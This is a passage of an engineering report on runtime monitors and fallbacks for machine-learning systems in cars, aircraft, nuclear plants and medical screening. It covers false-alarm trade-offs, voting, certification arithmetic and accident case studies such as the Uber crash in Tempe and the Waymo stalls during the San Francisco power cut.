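Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared 15 combinations of monitor and test data. They found no good evidence in any of the 15 that the monitor lowered the total cost, even though the monitors passed 61 of 75 checks on five common measures of accuracy and timing. Thresholds also transferred badly. One type of monitor was set to a false-alarm rate of 5% on validation data but reached 26.5% on new tasks.

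Changing the response to an alarm helped more than any of the detectors did. When an alarm triggered a short recovery movement instead of a full reset, the extra cost fell by a factor of between 3 and 13, but it was still not clearly lower than the cost of leaving the robot alone. A monitor can also be worthwhile when failures are common, as one was for a deliberately weakened model that failed in 34% of its attempts. All the failures in the experiment were attempts that ran out of time. If a failing robot could injure someone, *B* would be much larger, and so would the tolerable rate of false alarms.

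### Requiring several alarms in a row

The most common way to suppress false alarms is a persistence filter, which passes on an alarm only after *k* rejections in a row. If the monitor wrongly rejects each output independently with probability *f*, it wrongly rejects *k* given outputs in a row with probability *f*ᵏ. For *f* = 0.001 and *k* = 3, this probability is one in a billion. At 36,000 outputs an hour, the monitor would falsely interrupt the detector about once every 28,000 hours, instead of 36 times an hour.

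The filter pays for this with delay. At ten outputs a second, waiting for two more rejections takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h covers seven metres. That is more time than the braking example with the stationary lorry could spare. The delay grows if the monitor misses some of the wrong outputs, because each miss resets the count. If it catches each one independently with probability *c*, the average wait for *k* rejections in a row is

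(1 − *c*ᵏ) / ((1 − *c*)*c*ᵏ)

outputs. With *c* = 0.95 and *k* = 3, this is 3.3 outputs. With *c* = 0.5, it is 14 outputs, or 1.4 seconds, and the car has gone 50 metres. An error that lasts for only one or two outputs always gets through.

The large reduction in false alarms depends on errors being independent from one frame to the next, which they are not, because a puddle or an oddly painted lorry usually stays in view. Suppose 0.1% of outputs still cause false alarms, but each false alarm has an 80% chance of continuing in the next output. Runs of false alarms then start 7.2 times an hour, and 64% of them (0.8²) last for at least three outputs, long enough to pass the filter. This leaves 4.6 false interruptions an hour, more than 100,000 times as many as if the errors were independent.

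Hospital data suggest that real alarms behave more like this than like independent events. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) cites a study of 316,688 alarms in which a two-second delay would have removed 25% of them and a five-second delay 49%.

A persistence filter works well if false alarms are brief and real errors last. A gentler version keeps a counter that rises with each suspicious message and falls with each normal one. *Hardware Fingerprinting for the ARINC 429 Avionic Bus* (2020) models such a counter for an aircraft data link, where the monitor looks for messages from a rogue device. Even if 40% of genuine messages looked suspicious, a threshold of 50 reduced the probability of a false alarm on a ten-hour flight to practically zero. With a weak detector and a threshold of 100, the monitor took two seconds to find the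 rogue device. That is fast enough for a device that stays connected, but a car at 130 km/h travels 72 metres in that time. The model also gives each message a fixed probability of looking suspicious, so a cause that affected many messages in a row would weaken the result.

Correlation can also make a monitor raise fewer alarms than its designers intended. Some monitors calculate a statistic over a sliding window of recent inputs, and neighbouring windows share most of their data. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) reports that designers who ignore this overlap get a longer time between false detections than they specified, and that the difference grows with the window size. Such a detector may also miss far more real changes than its designers realise. In practice, designers can correct for this by measuring the false alarm rate. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation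 of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) recommends running the system without attacks for a long time at each of several thresholds, then choosing the threshold from the resulting table.

More recent methods accumulate evidence over time under a fixed limit on false alarms. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) does this for a learned function meant to certify that a system stays within safe states. The designer can choose how the alarm boundary changes over time, but a boundary that prevents more false alarms also takes longer to detect a real deterioration.

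*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) shows how many real dangers a system can miss when it filters out false alarms. The last-resort brake it describes generally activates only after several urgent sensor scans in a row. When something crossed the car's path, the system braked needlessly in 799 of 71,497 trials without a collision (1.12%), but it failed to brake in 24.2% of the 34,663 collisions that braking could have avoided. When a vehicle ahead braked, a danger that usually builds up over more scans, it missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. The paper justifies this balance by arguing that the main driving system should deal with most crossings first, but the same setting would be hard to defend in a car whose main system had just fallen silent.

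### Combining monitors

Engineers can also require two monitors to agree before the gate closes. Suppose each monitor catches 95% of errors and wrongly rejects 0.1% of correct outputs, independently of the other. If both have to raise the alarm (an AND rule), false alarms fall from 36 an hour to one in about 28 hours, but the share of missed errors nearly doubles, from 5% to 9.75%. If either can raise it (an OR rule), the share of missed errors falls to 0.25%, but false alarms double to 72 an hour.

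Process plants often choose a compromise, in which three sensors watch the same pressure or temperature and the plant shuts down if at least two of them demand it. Ye gives the formulas for false shutdowns. Let *λ* be the rate at which one sensor raises a false demand, *T* the time until someone repairs it, and *β* the share of false demands with a common cause that affects all the sensors at once. The rate is *λ* for a single sensor and 3*λ* if any one of three can shut the plant down. For two out of three it is

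6(1 − *β*)²*λ*²*T* + *βλ*.

Any of the three sensors may fail first, and either of the other two must then fail before the repair, which gives the factor of six. The second term covers failures with a common cause.

The table assumes that each sensor raises a false demand once in ten years and misses 1% of real ones, that repairs take a day, and that a tenth of the failures of each kind have a common cause.

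| Sensors needed for a shutdown | One false shutdown in | Real demands missed |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 10 years | 1% |
| One of two | 5 years | 0.11% |
| Two of two | 100 years | 1.9% |
| One of three | 3.3 years | 0.10% |
| Two of three | 99 years | 0.12% |

Two-out-of-three voting is nearly as good as the best arrangement in each column, which explains its popularity. It requires three sensors, and almost all the remaining failures are common-cause failures.

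That last point limits what voting can do for a trained model. Three monitors that read the same camera image can all be triggered by the same puddle, glare or unusual lorry. If 60% of their false alarms have such shared causes, voting still leaves about 22 of the 36 false alarms an hour. Lundteigen and Rausand describe the same problem in a plant, where a fire detector may respond to reflected sunlight as it would to a flame. Three detectors facing the same reflection will all vote for a shutdown. Lundteigen and Rausand add such false demands to the total separately, because the sensors are working as designed and the voting formula does not cover these demands.

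Monitors that respond to different things avoid this, but they also seldom catch the same real errors. In the runway results, the image statistics alone had a safety gain of 0.041, the box monitor 0.040, and the two under an OR rule 0.071, so both must have caught the same error in 0.041 + 0.040 − 0.071 = 0.010 of the images. The same arithmetic gives the results for other rules, though the small numbers are approximate because the published figures have only three decimals.

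| Rule for rejecting an image | Safety gain | Availability cost | Alarms justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three monitors | 0.097 | 0.311 | 24% |
| At least two of the three | 0.025 | 0.058 | 30% |
| Image statistics and box monitor both | 0.010 | 0.014 | 42% |
| Box monitor alone | 0.040 | 0.066 | 38% |

The majority vote would have lost less than a fifth as much availability as the OR rule, but it would have caught only 12% of the errors. The box monitor alone caught 20%, with nearly the same loss of availability as the vote. It was the only one of the three monitors that responded to problems in the network itself, and the two input checks would usually have outvoted it. Voting suits three plant sensors because they all measure the same pressure, so one reading can confirm another. When a network labels a pedestrian in good light as a statue, a brightness check detects nothing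 wrong, so a rule that requires that check to trigger misses the error.

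## What has happened in service: stopped cars, muted brakes and rejected scans

Companies seldom publish how often their monitors reject an output, or how often those rejections are right. Most of the evidence therefore comes from accident reports, recalls and complaints by cities, which describe occasions when something went wrong. The withheld output in these cases may be a decision to cross a junction, a braking command or a diagnosis.

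### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars recognised the dark lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The car does not cross until the staff answer.

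The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, and some cars stood waiting in traffic. The most detailed count is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator that repeats figures from Waymo. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the area of the power cut, and they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96% of these cases the car eventually drove on. In the others, as many as 64, somebody probably had to fetch the car. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the number of stops, since the average car stopped about twice.

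One stationary car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of fire crews at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. A public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m., which stopped new trips but did not clear the cars that were already stuck. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m.

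Requesting human help works well when one car at a time needs it. A power cut makes hundreds of cars request help at once from the same group of staff. If 829 cars did so at the same moment and 20 people each needed 30 seconds per request, the last car would wait about 21 minutes. The real ratio of staff to cars is not public. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose it or to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

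The stopped cars also blocked one another. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, staff may have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the remote system treats each car separately.

Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. It told the hearing that it had also trained more hotline dispatchers and introduced a way of ranking urgent problems. Giving the cars power-cut information amounts to loosening the rejection threshold. This reduces safety only slightly if most of the requests were false alarms, meaning that the car would have crossed correctly without help, but it is unclear whether they were. Waymo states in its filing to the regulator that, without an expert's review of each stop, it cannot always tell whether the car needed the remote help it received.

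Driverless cars can also carry on when they should stop. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after several had entered a construction closure. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, and says that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. A closed road is outside the conditions in which the cars should drive, so they should have stopped before entering. No public information links these incidents to the changes Waymo made after the power cut.

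### A fleet that stopped in Wuhan

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service began to stop in the roads of Wuhan. Police counted more than 100 stopped cars and, in a preliminary investigation, blamed a "system malfunction", AP reported. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that Apollo Go has over 1,000 vehicles in the city and that the suspected failure triggered safety stops. It is not publicly known what the cars detected.

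One passenger's car stopped after turning a corner and displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. The passenger pressed an emergency button, was told that staff were on their way, and eventually climbed out alone. The doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to step into heavy traffic, according to a police officer quoted by GDN Online. Some cars had stopped on an expressway. Police reported no injuries, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes passengers stranded for hours and online videos in which other vehicles had hit stopped cars from behind.

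*System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan* (Cheng, 2026) reported that on 3 April the authorities were still investigating the cause and Apollo Go had not formally responded. No technical changes had been made public by then.

If safety stops did halt the cars, each car may have responded to a fault as its designers intended. But a car standing on an expressway is not in a safe state. The number of stopped cars also overwhelmed the second fallback, the staff who collect them. A crew that can recover one car an hour can keep up with a fleet of 1,000 if each car breaks down independently once in 1,000 hours. The same crew would need about four days to recover 100 cars that stopped together.

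### The Cruise car that moved again

A driverless Cruise car was right to stop after an accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, but it caused further harm by moving again. A car with a human driver had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car detected a person and stopped, but only after running over her. It then misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision and pulled over with the woman beneath it, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres), as Fortune (2024) reports. She survived with severe injuries.

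The engineering consultancy Exponent identified several errors behind the car's decision to move. According to a summary of its report in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and estimated its own position inaccurately. Without these errors, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

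Pulling over is usually a sensible fallback, and the rules on minimal risk manoeuvres favour leaving the traffic lane. But the Cruise car based its decision to move on a wrong classification, which no monitor rejected. A fallback that depends on perception needs a rule for doubtful cases. After a collision with an unidentified object, the car should stay put until somebody has checked underneath and around it. This would block traffic after many harmless bumps, but that is much less harmful than dragging a person.

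Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023. According to the company's description, quoted by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the collision detection system could make a car try to pull over after some collisions when it should have remained stationary. By then California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, according to the state, Cruise had failed to disclose in a meeting the morning after a collision that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

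### Two Teslas at a standstill

In October 2025, two Tesla drivers died after their cars stopped in live freeway lanes. Both cars were 2020 Model 3s with driver assistance, which requires the driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* covers the first crash, and *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes both.

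On 6 October at about 9:25 p.m., a car was stopped in the centre eastbound lane of Interstate 4 in Florida. An articulated lorry tried to avoid it but clipped its rear, pushing the car into a second lorry. On 31 October, just after 3 a.m., a Ford pickup hit the back of the other car on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona.

Electrek matched the crashes to reports Tesla had filed with NHTSA. In both reports, Tesla recorded the driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" and the speed as zero. Tesla redacted the description of each crash, so the reports do not show what the system had detected or whether it had braked. It also redacted the software version and whether the road was one on which the system should operate. Any changes Tesla made in response are not public either.

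The cause is therefore still unknown. The system may have braked for an obstacle that was not there. Electrek also considers it possible that the driver in Florida had a medical emergency and that the system was holding the car at a standstill. In that case, stopping might have been the right response to an unresponsive driver, but the car stopped in a dangerous place. Braking for a nonexistent obstacle would call for fewer false alarms, whereas a medical emergency would call for a fallback that can move the car out of its lane.

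A stationary car is hard to avoid at motorway speeds. A lorry travelling at 65 mph (105 km/h) needs about 128 metres to stop if its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². At night, the driver may not recognise that the lights ahead belong to a stationary car until the lorry is much closer than that.

### The Uber car that suppressed its brakes

Fear of needless braking can lead engineers to mute a correct alarm. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself with a human operator on board hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In its accident report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used recorded data to reconstruct the last six seconds before the impact.

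| Seconds before impact | What the system detected | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A "vehicle", not in the car's path | Drove on at 71 km/h |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | An object that switched between "other" and "vehicle" | Drove on |
| 2.6 | A "bicycle", not in the car's path | Drove on |
| 1.5 | An "other" object, partly in its lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A "bicycle" in its path, and an emergency | Suppressed braking for one second |
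| 0.2 | The emergency continued | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | No change | The operator took the wheel at 63 km/h |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate her speed and assumed that she was standing still. An object of type "other" counted as an obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. The planner was therefore less cautious around objects the software could not identify, when labelling a doubtful object as unknown is safe only if the planner becomes more cautious.

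Uber's engineers called the one-second delay "action suppression". It began whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. During the delay, the system checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told the investigators that it had introduced the delay because it was concerned about extreme manoeuvres after false alarms. The delay worked like a persistence filter, and a car at 70 km/h travels about 19 metres in that second.

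If the hazard remained after the delay, the car braked hard only when this could still prevent the collision, not merely to reduce the impact. In Tempe, the delay had used up almost all the remaining time, so the car only sounded an alert and prepared to slow down gently.

The limit on how fast braking could build up also mattered, so removing the delay alone would have brought only part of the available benefit. At 5 m/s³, full braking of 7 m/s² takes 1.4 seconds to develop, and only 1.2 seconds were left. Based on the recorded speeds, and assuming brakes that respond instantly, a car that started braking at once under this limit would still have hit the woman at roughly 50 km/h. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 35 km/h.

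Uber relied on the operator to intervene in an emergency, but she received no signal when the suppression began. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent 34% of the driving time looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react. It also cited research showing that people detect failures less reliably when an automated system rarely fails, so the operator becomes a less reliable fallback as the car improves.

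Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was another potential fallback, but Uber had switched it off because its radar and the radar of Uber's system could interfere, and the brakes were not designed to prioritize between commands from the two. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement and assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

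Uber restarted testing in December 2018 with Volvo's system active. The software now kept an object's history when its classification changed, and accounted for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Uber gradually shortened the action suppression, testing the effect, before removing it, and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable collision. In Uber's own simulation, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash.

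Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay. That suggests the delay had prevented few of them, but the evidence is limited because the company was by then testing only on a one-mile loop, at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), down from 45 mph. A slower car has more time to brake gently, so a false alarm is less likely to cause an extreme manoeuvre.

### Investigations of needless braking

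Uber had reason to worry about false alarms. Electrek reported in August 2026 that Tesla's "phantom braking", in which the car brakes hard for obstacles that do not exist, had led to an NHTSA investigation and a class-action lawsuit. It has also published footage of an eight-car pile-up that it attributes to such braking.

In October 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars after a software update that could interrupt communication between two onboard chips. According to the company's notice to NHTSA, the neural networks that process video then ran less consistently and could output wrong speeds for other vehicles, which led to false collision warnings and emergency braking. Tesla disabled collision warning and emergency braking in affected cars and sent out corrected software within days. The interruption should have resulted in missing speeds, but the networks produced wrong ones and the braking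 system acted on them.

Disabling emergency braking prevented false alarms but also removed protection against real collisions until the new software arrived. That was probably acceptable for a few days in cars with attentive drivers. Uber had made a similar trade for a whole test programme when it switched off Volvo's system, which its own software did not fully replace.

### Rejected scans in Thailand

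When a medical model withholds an answer, the patient has to wait or travel. In 2018 and 2019, nurses at 11 Thai clinics used a Google model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) reports observations of the model in use.

The system checked the quality of each photograph and rejected those with blur or dark areas, even if the model could have made a confident prediction. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Many clinics could not darken the room where nurses took the photographs, so poor images were routine.

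A patient usually needs a result for both eyes, so the rejection rate per patient is higher than the rate per image. If the rejections were independent, about 38% of patients (1 − 0.79²) would have had an image rejected for at least one eye. The actual share was probably lower, since whatever spoils one photograph tends to spoil the other.

Under the original procedure, patients with an ungradable image received a referral to an eye specialist, which could mean a long journey for someone with healthy eyes. Nurses retook photographs and became frustrated when the system rejected images that looked usable to them. Google and its partners then kept the quality check but changed the fallback, so that specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patient's records before deciding on a referral.

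*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) covers a later deployment at nine Thai primary care sites. For the answers the system did deliver, it reports an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease. Of 7,651 patients, 31.5% were referred, but this figure combines referrals for eye disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so it does not show whether the burden of rejected scans had fallen.

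### The alarms nobody records

In most of these cases, the fallback caused much of the harm or failed to prevent it. Waymo's remote staff could not keep up, the Cruise car moved when it should have stayed still, and Uber's operator was looking at her phone. Better error detection would have helped in some cases, but it would not have shortened the queue in San Francisco or given a Thai patient a nearby specialist.

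That pattern partly reflects how such cases become public. When a monitor rejects a wrong output and the fallback works, nothing happens that journalists or accident investigators would look into. Even visible failures go unrecorded when staff are busy. San Francisco identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and SFMTA warns that it undercounted them because its staff prioritised keeping services running over paperwork.

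The benefit of an alarm is harder to measure than the disruption it causes. Waymo (2026) describes a separate onboard system that checks every path its driving software proposes and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. Once the system blocks a path, nobody can observe what would have happened if the car had followed it. Engineers can replay the scene in simulation, as Uber did after Tempe, but the result depends on how the simulation models other road users.

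Crash statistics avoid this problem by measuring what happened to the whole fleet. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which Sataua reports, found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. This is good evidence about the cars as a whole, but it doesn't show how much any monitor contributed. It also omits some of the harm caused by stopping, because an ambulance delayed 40 minutes by a stationary robotaxi does not appear in the robotaxi's crash record.

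California's reports on stops longer than two minutes come closer to recording how often cars fall silent. SFMTA has no access to the details, because Waymo claims they are confidential. Even if the details were public, an expert would have to judge each stop before anyone could count the false alarms.

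## How a claim of fail-silence is tested and certified

No monitor catches every error, so engineers can only claim that a component is fail-silent up to a stated rate of missed errors. If *p* is the model's error rate and *m* is the share of its errors that the monitor misses, wrong outputs get through at the rate

*p* × *m*.

If a model gets one output in 1,000 wrong and its monitor misses 1% of those errors, the system delivers one wrong output in 100,000. This rate is the simplest version of what Guerin and colleagues call residual hazard.

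The formula lets engineers replace one very large test with two smaller ones, but only if the monitor misses the model's own errors as often as it misses artificial ones. Without the formula, they would have to check about a million outputs against the right answers to see ten missed errors at that rate. With it, they can measure the model's error rate on about 10,000 outputs, which would contain about ten errors. They can then test the monitor by making 1,000 wrong outputs themselves, for instance by deleting a pedestrian from correct lists, and counting how many it misses.

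### Why the two rates do not multiply

Suppose that 1% of a car's images show low sun, and that both the pedestrian network and its monitor do badly on them.

| | Clear images | Low sun | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of images | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| Network errs on | 0.01% | 10% | 0.11% |
| Monitor misses, of artificial errors | 1% | 50% | 1.49% |

Low-sun images alone produce one missed error in every 2,000 images overall (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005). This is about 30 times the rate obtained by multiplying the two overall rates, which is one in about 61,000. Nine-tenths of the network's errors occur in low sun, where the monitor misses half of them, so it misses about 46% of the network's real errors, compared with 1.5% of the artificial ones.

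Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula for two fallible channels, A and B. Both fail on the same input with probability

*p*(A) × *p*(B) + Cov(*θ*(A), *θ*(B)),

where *θ* is a channel's probability of failure on a particular input, and the covariance measures how far the two channels find the same inputs hard. In the example, the product is about 0.000016 and the covariance about 0.000485, so nearly all the risk lies in the term that the shortcut leaves out. Engineers typically don't know the covariance and cannot easily estimate it.

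*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI systems that write and check software, proposes looking for dependence between the writer and the checker by running both on a set of cases with known flaws. Some flaws come from the writer and others from elsewhere, and flaw-free cases serve as controls. The paper recommends a separate figure for each class of flaw, because a checker may be independent of the writer on one class and not on another. For a pedestrian detector, the classes might be low sun, fog and partly hidden people. The paper also recommends measuring again whenever either system changes.

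### When a better model weakens its monitor

An experiment in a driving simulator shows why the measurement has to be repeated. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) trained a neural network to do all the driving and saved five versions during training. Their monitor was a conventional program that tracked obstacles by lidar, a sensor the network did not use, and braked if the car came too close to one.

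Each version drove 2,400 scenarios, covering 150 trips at four traffic levels with four random variations each. It first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The same drive was then replayed with the monitor, whose alarms could brake the car only in the last two seconds before the crash, because an earlier false alarm would have slowed the car and it might never have met the hazard.

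The table compares the second version with the fifth, which had the most training. Crashes are per kilometre.

| Traffic | Version | Crashes without monitor | Share prevented | Crashes with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 2 | 0.48 | 73% | 0.130 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 5 | 0.32 | 54% | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
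| Twice the vehicles | 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |
| Twice both | 2 | 0.74 | 74% | 0.192 |
| Twice both | 5 | 0.55 | 60% | 0.220 |

Without the monitor, version 5 was safer than version 2 at every level of traffic, but with the monitor it crashed more often than version 2 at every level, by 13% on average. An engineer who measured the monitor's coverage on version 2 and assumed it still held for version 5 would have underestimated the crash rate by 39%.

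There were at most 600 crashes per version at each level, so the 4% difference in normal traffic could be due to chance. The fall in coverage from 76% to 57% is much too large to be explained that way. Training helped overall, since version 1 crashed more often than the other two versions both with and without the monitor.

The cause is a change in the mix of hazards. Suppose an early version creates 100 hazards and the monitor can handle 80 of them, such as a slow approach to a parked car. The other 20, such as a pedestrian stepping out from the side, happen too suddenly for the monitor and end in a crash, so coverage is 80%. If further training removes 60 of the easy hazards, coverage falls to 50%, but there are still 20 crashes. The car becomes less safe only if the new version also creates new hazards that the monitor cannot handle, perhaps because it drives faster. Five of those would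 raise the number of crashes from 20 to 25, even though the total number of hazards has fallen from 100 to 45. Terrosi and colleagues describe both effects.

The paper presents the result as proof that retraining can reduce a monitor's coverage, but doesn't claim that this is common. The car crashed every few kilometres even at its best, and the mix of hazards may change differently in a mature car. The set-up also allowed the monitor to prevent crashes but never to cause one. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with a better driving model. A repeat would be worth doing because, if any retraining can reduce coverage, engineers have to test the model and the monitor together after every update, which is expensive.

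A related experiment changed the vehicle instead of the model. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) tests a "shield", a monitor that uses a formula for braking distance to override dangerous commands. When the researchers made the simulated vehicle heavier or its brakes weaker without updating the formula, the vehicle began to collide with obstacles. Updating the formula ended the collisions in all the settings they tried, but with weak brakes the shield then intervened more often. The repair was easy because the researchers knew what had changed, whereas a retrained network does not come with a list of changes.

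### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody expected it to be free of faults, so it was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it may contain no design faults.

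Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. "Perfect" here means that B will never suffer a critical failure because of its design, however long it runs. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The reactor is in danger only if both channels fail on the same demand.
2. If B is perfect, it never fails, so danger requires that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
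4. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about its design and does not vary from one demand to the next. A's failure on a hard demand therefore doesn't make it any likelier that B is imperfect.
5. The probability of danger is therefore at most *p*(A fails) × *p*(B is imperfect).

The covariance disappears because the second factor is now the probability that B's design contains a fault, rather than a failure rate. Engineers can lower that probability by keeping B small and proving mathematically that its program meets its specification.

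Assessors have to estimate both numbers, and their estimates may still be linked. If A fails in a test because somebody misunderstood the requirements, the same misunderstanding may have gone into B. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term *C* for causes common to both channels. With a *C* of one in 100,000, a failure rate of one in 1,000 for A and a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the limit is

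0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002,

or one failure in 50,000 demands. Improving the channels soon stops helping. If both figures were one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but *C* would keep the limit at about one in 100,000.

For a monitor that watches a working system, as in an aircraft, they extend the calculation to needless activations. The risk per hour is at most

*c*₁ × (*M*₁ + *F* × *P*₁) + *c*₂ × (*M*₂ + *f* × *P*₂).

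The first half covers missed failures, where *c*₁ is the cost of one, *F* is the failure rate of the main system and *P*₁ is the probability that the monitor's design can miss a failure. The second half covers needless activations, where *c*₂ is the cost of one, *P*₂ is the probability that the monitor's design can cause them and *f* is how often it does so if it can. *M*₁ and *M*₂ cover parts that both channels share, such as sensors.

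A more reliable main system lowers the rate of missed errors but not the rate of needless activations. Suppose the main system fails once in 10,000 hours, *P*₁ and *P*₂ are both one in 1,000, and a flawed monitor raises a needless alarm once in 1,000 hours. Leaving shared parts aside, the expected rates are one missed error in ten million hours and one needless activation in one million hours. That is acceptable if an alarm only displays a warning to the pilots. If the alarm triggers a drastic action, the monitor needs stronger evidence against needless activations than against missed errors.

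In May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, went into a series of stalls. A monitor on board treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as a sign of a failed data connection. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a drastic response, a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover.

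Trying to avoid false alarms can also be dangerous. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device detected the low level, but the warning computer used its reading only if both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms.

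The monitor on Flight 903 worked as specified, so by their definition it could have been perfect. The specification was at fault, because a fast roll is a poor sign of a broken connection. They conclude that perfection applies only to the program, and that the accuracy of the property it checks varies from case to case.

This is a severe restriction for machine learning. The argument fits a gate that limits steering, or a Simplex monitor that knows the car's distance from a wall, but not a monitor that has to judge whether the network has overlooked a pedestrian. A program that compares features with stored ranges can be free of bugs and still miss half of a network's errors. If the monitor is itself a trained network, we cannot claim that even the program is perfect. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues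 (2023) think a perfect model is unlikely to exist for any real application, because failures are too easy to find.

### What a short trial proves

Such a monitor needs testing on real errors, and a small test gives only a rough estimate of its detection rate. FAME, the monitor Yang and Wang built, caught 29 of 31 silent failures in their difficult simulated drives and raised no false alarm in 100 ordinary ones. They report a detection rate of 93.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 78.6% to 99.2%, so the monitor may miss anywhere from less than one error in 100 to more than one in five.

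No false alarms in 100 runs does not mean a rate of zero either. The formula used earlier for a threshold with no observed errors gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of

1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3.0% per run.

Yang and Wang give 3.6% because they use a two-sided interval. They call this strong evidence that the monitor is reliable in ordinary conditions, which overstates the result. If each run lasted a minute, a rate of 3% per run would mean almost two false alarms an hour. To rule out a rate above one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the monitor would have to run for about 3,000 hours without a false alarm.

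The trial tested the monitor on the network's own errors, so it avoided the mistake of multiplying separate rates. Two of the 100 difficult runs ended with an error that neither part revealed, a rate of 2% (interval 0.2% to 7%). This rate applies only to the mixture of rain, glare and obstructions that the researchers chose to be hard.

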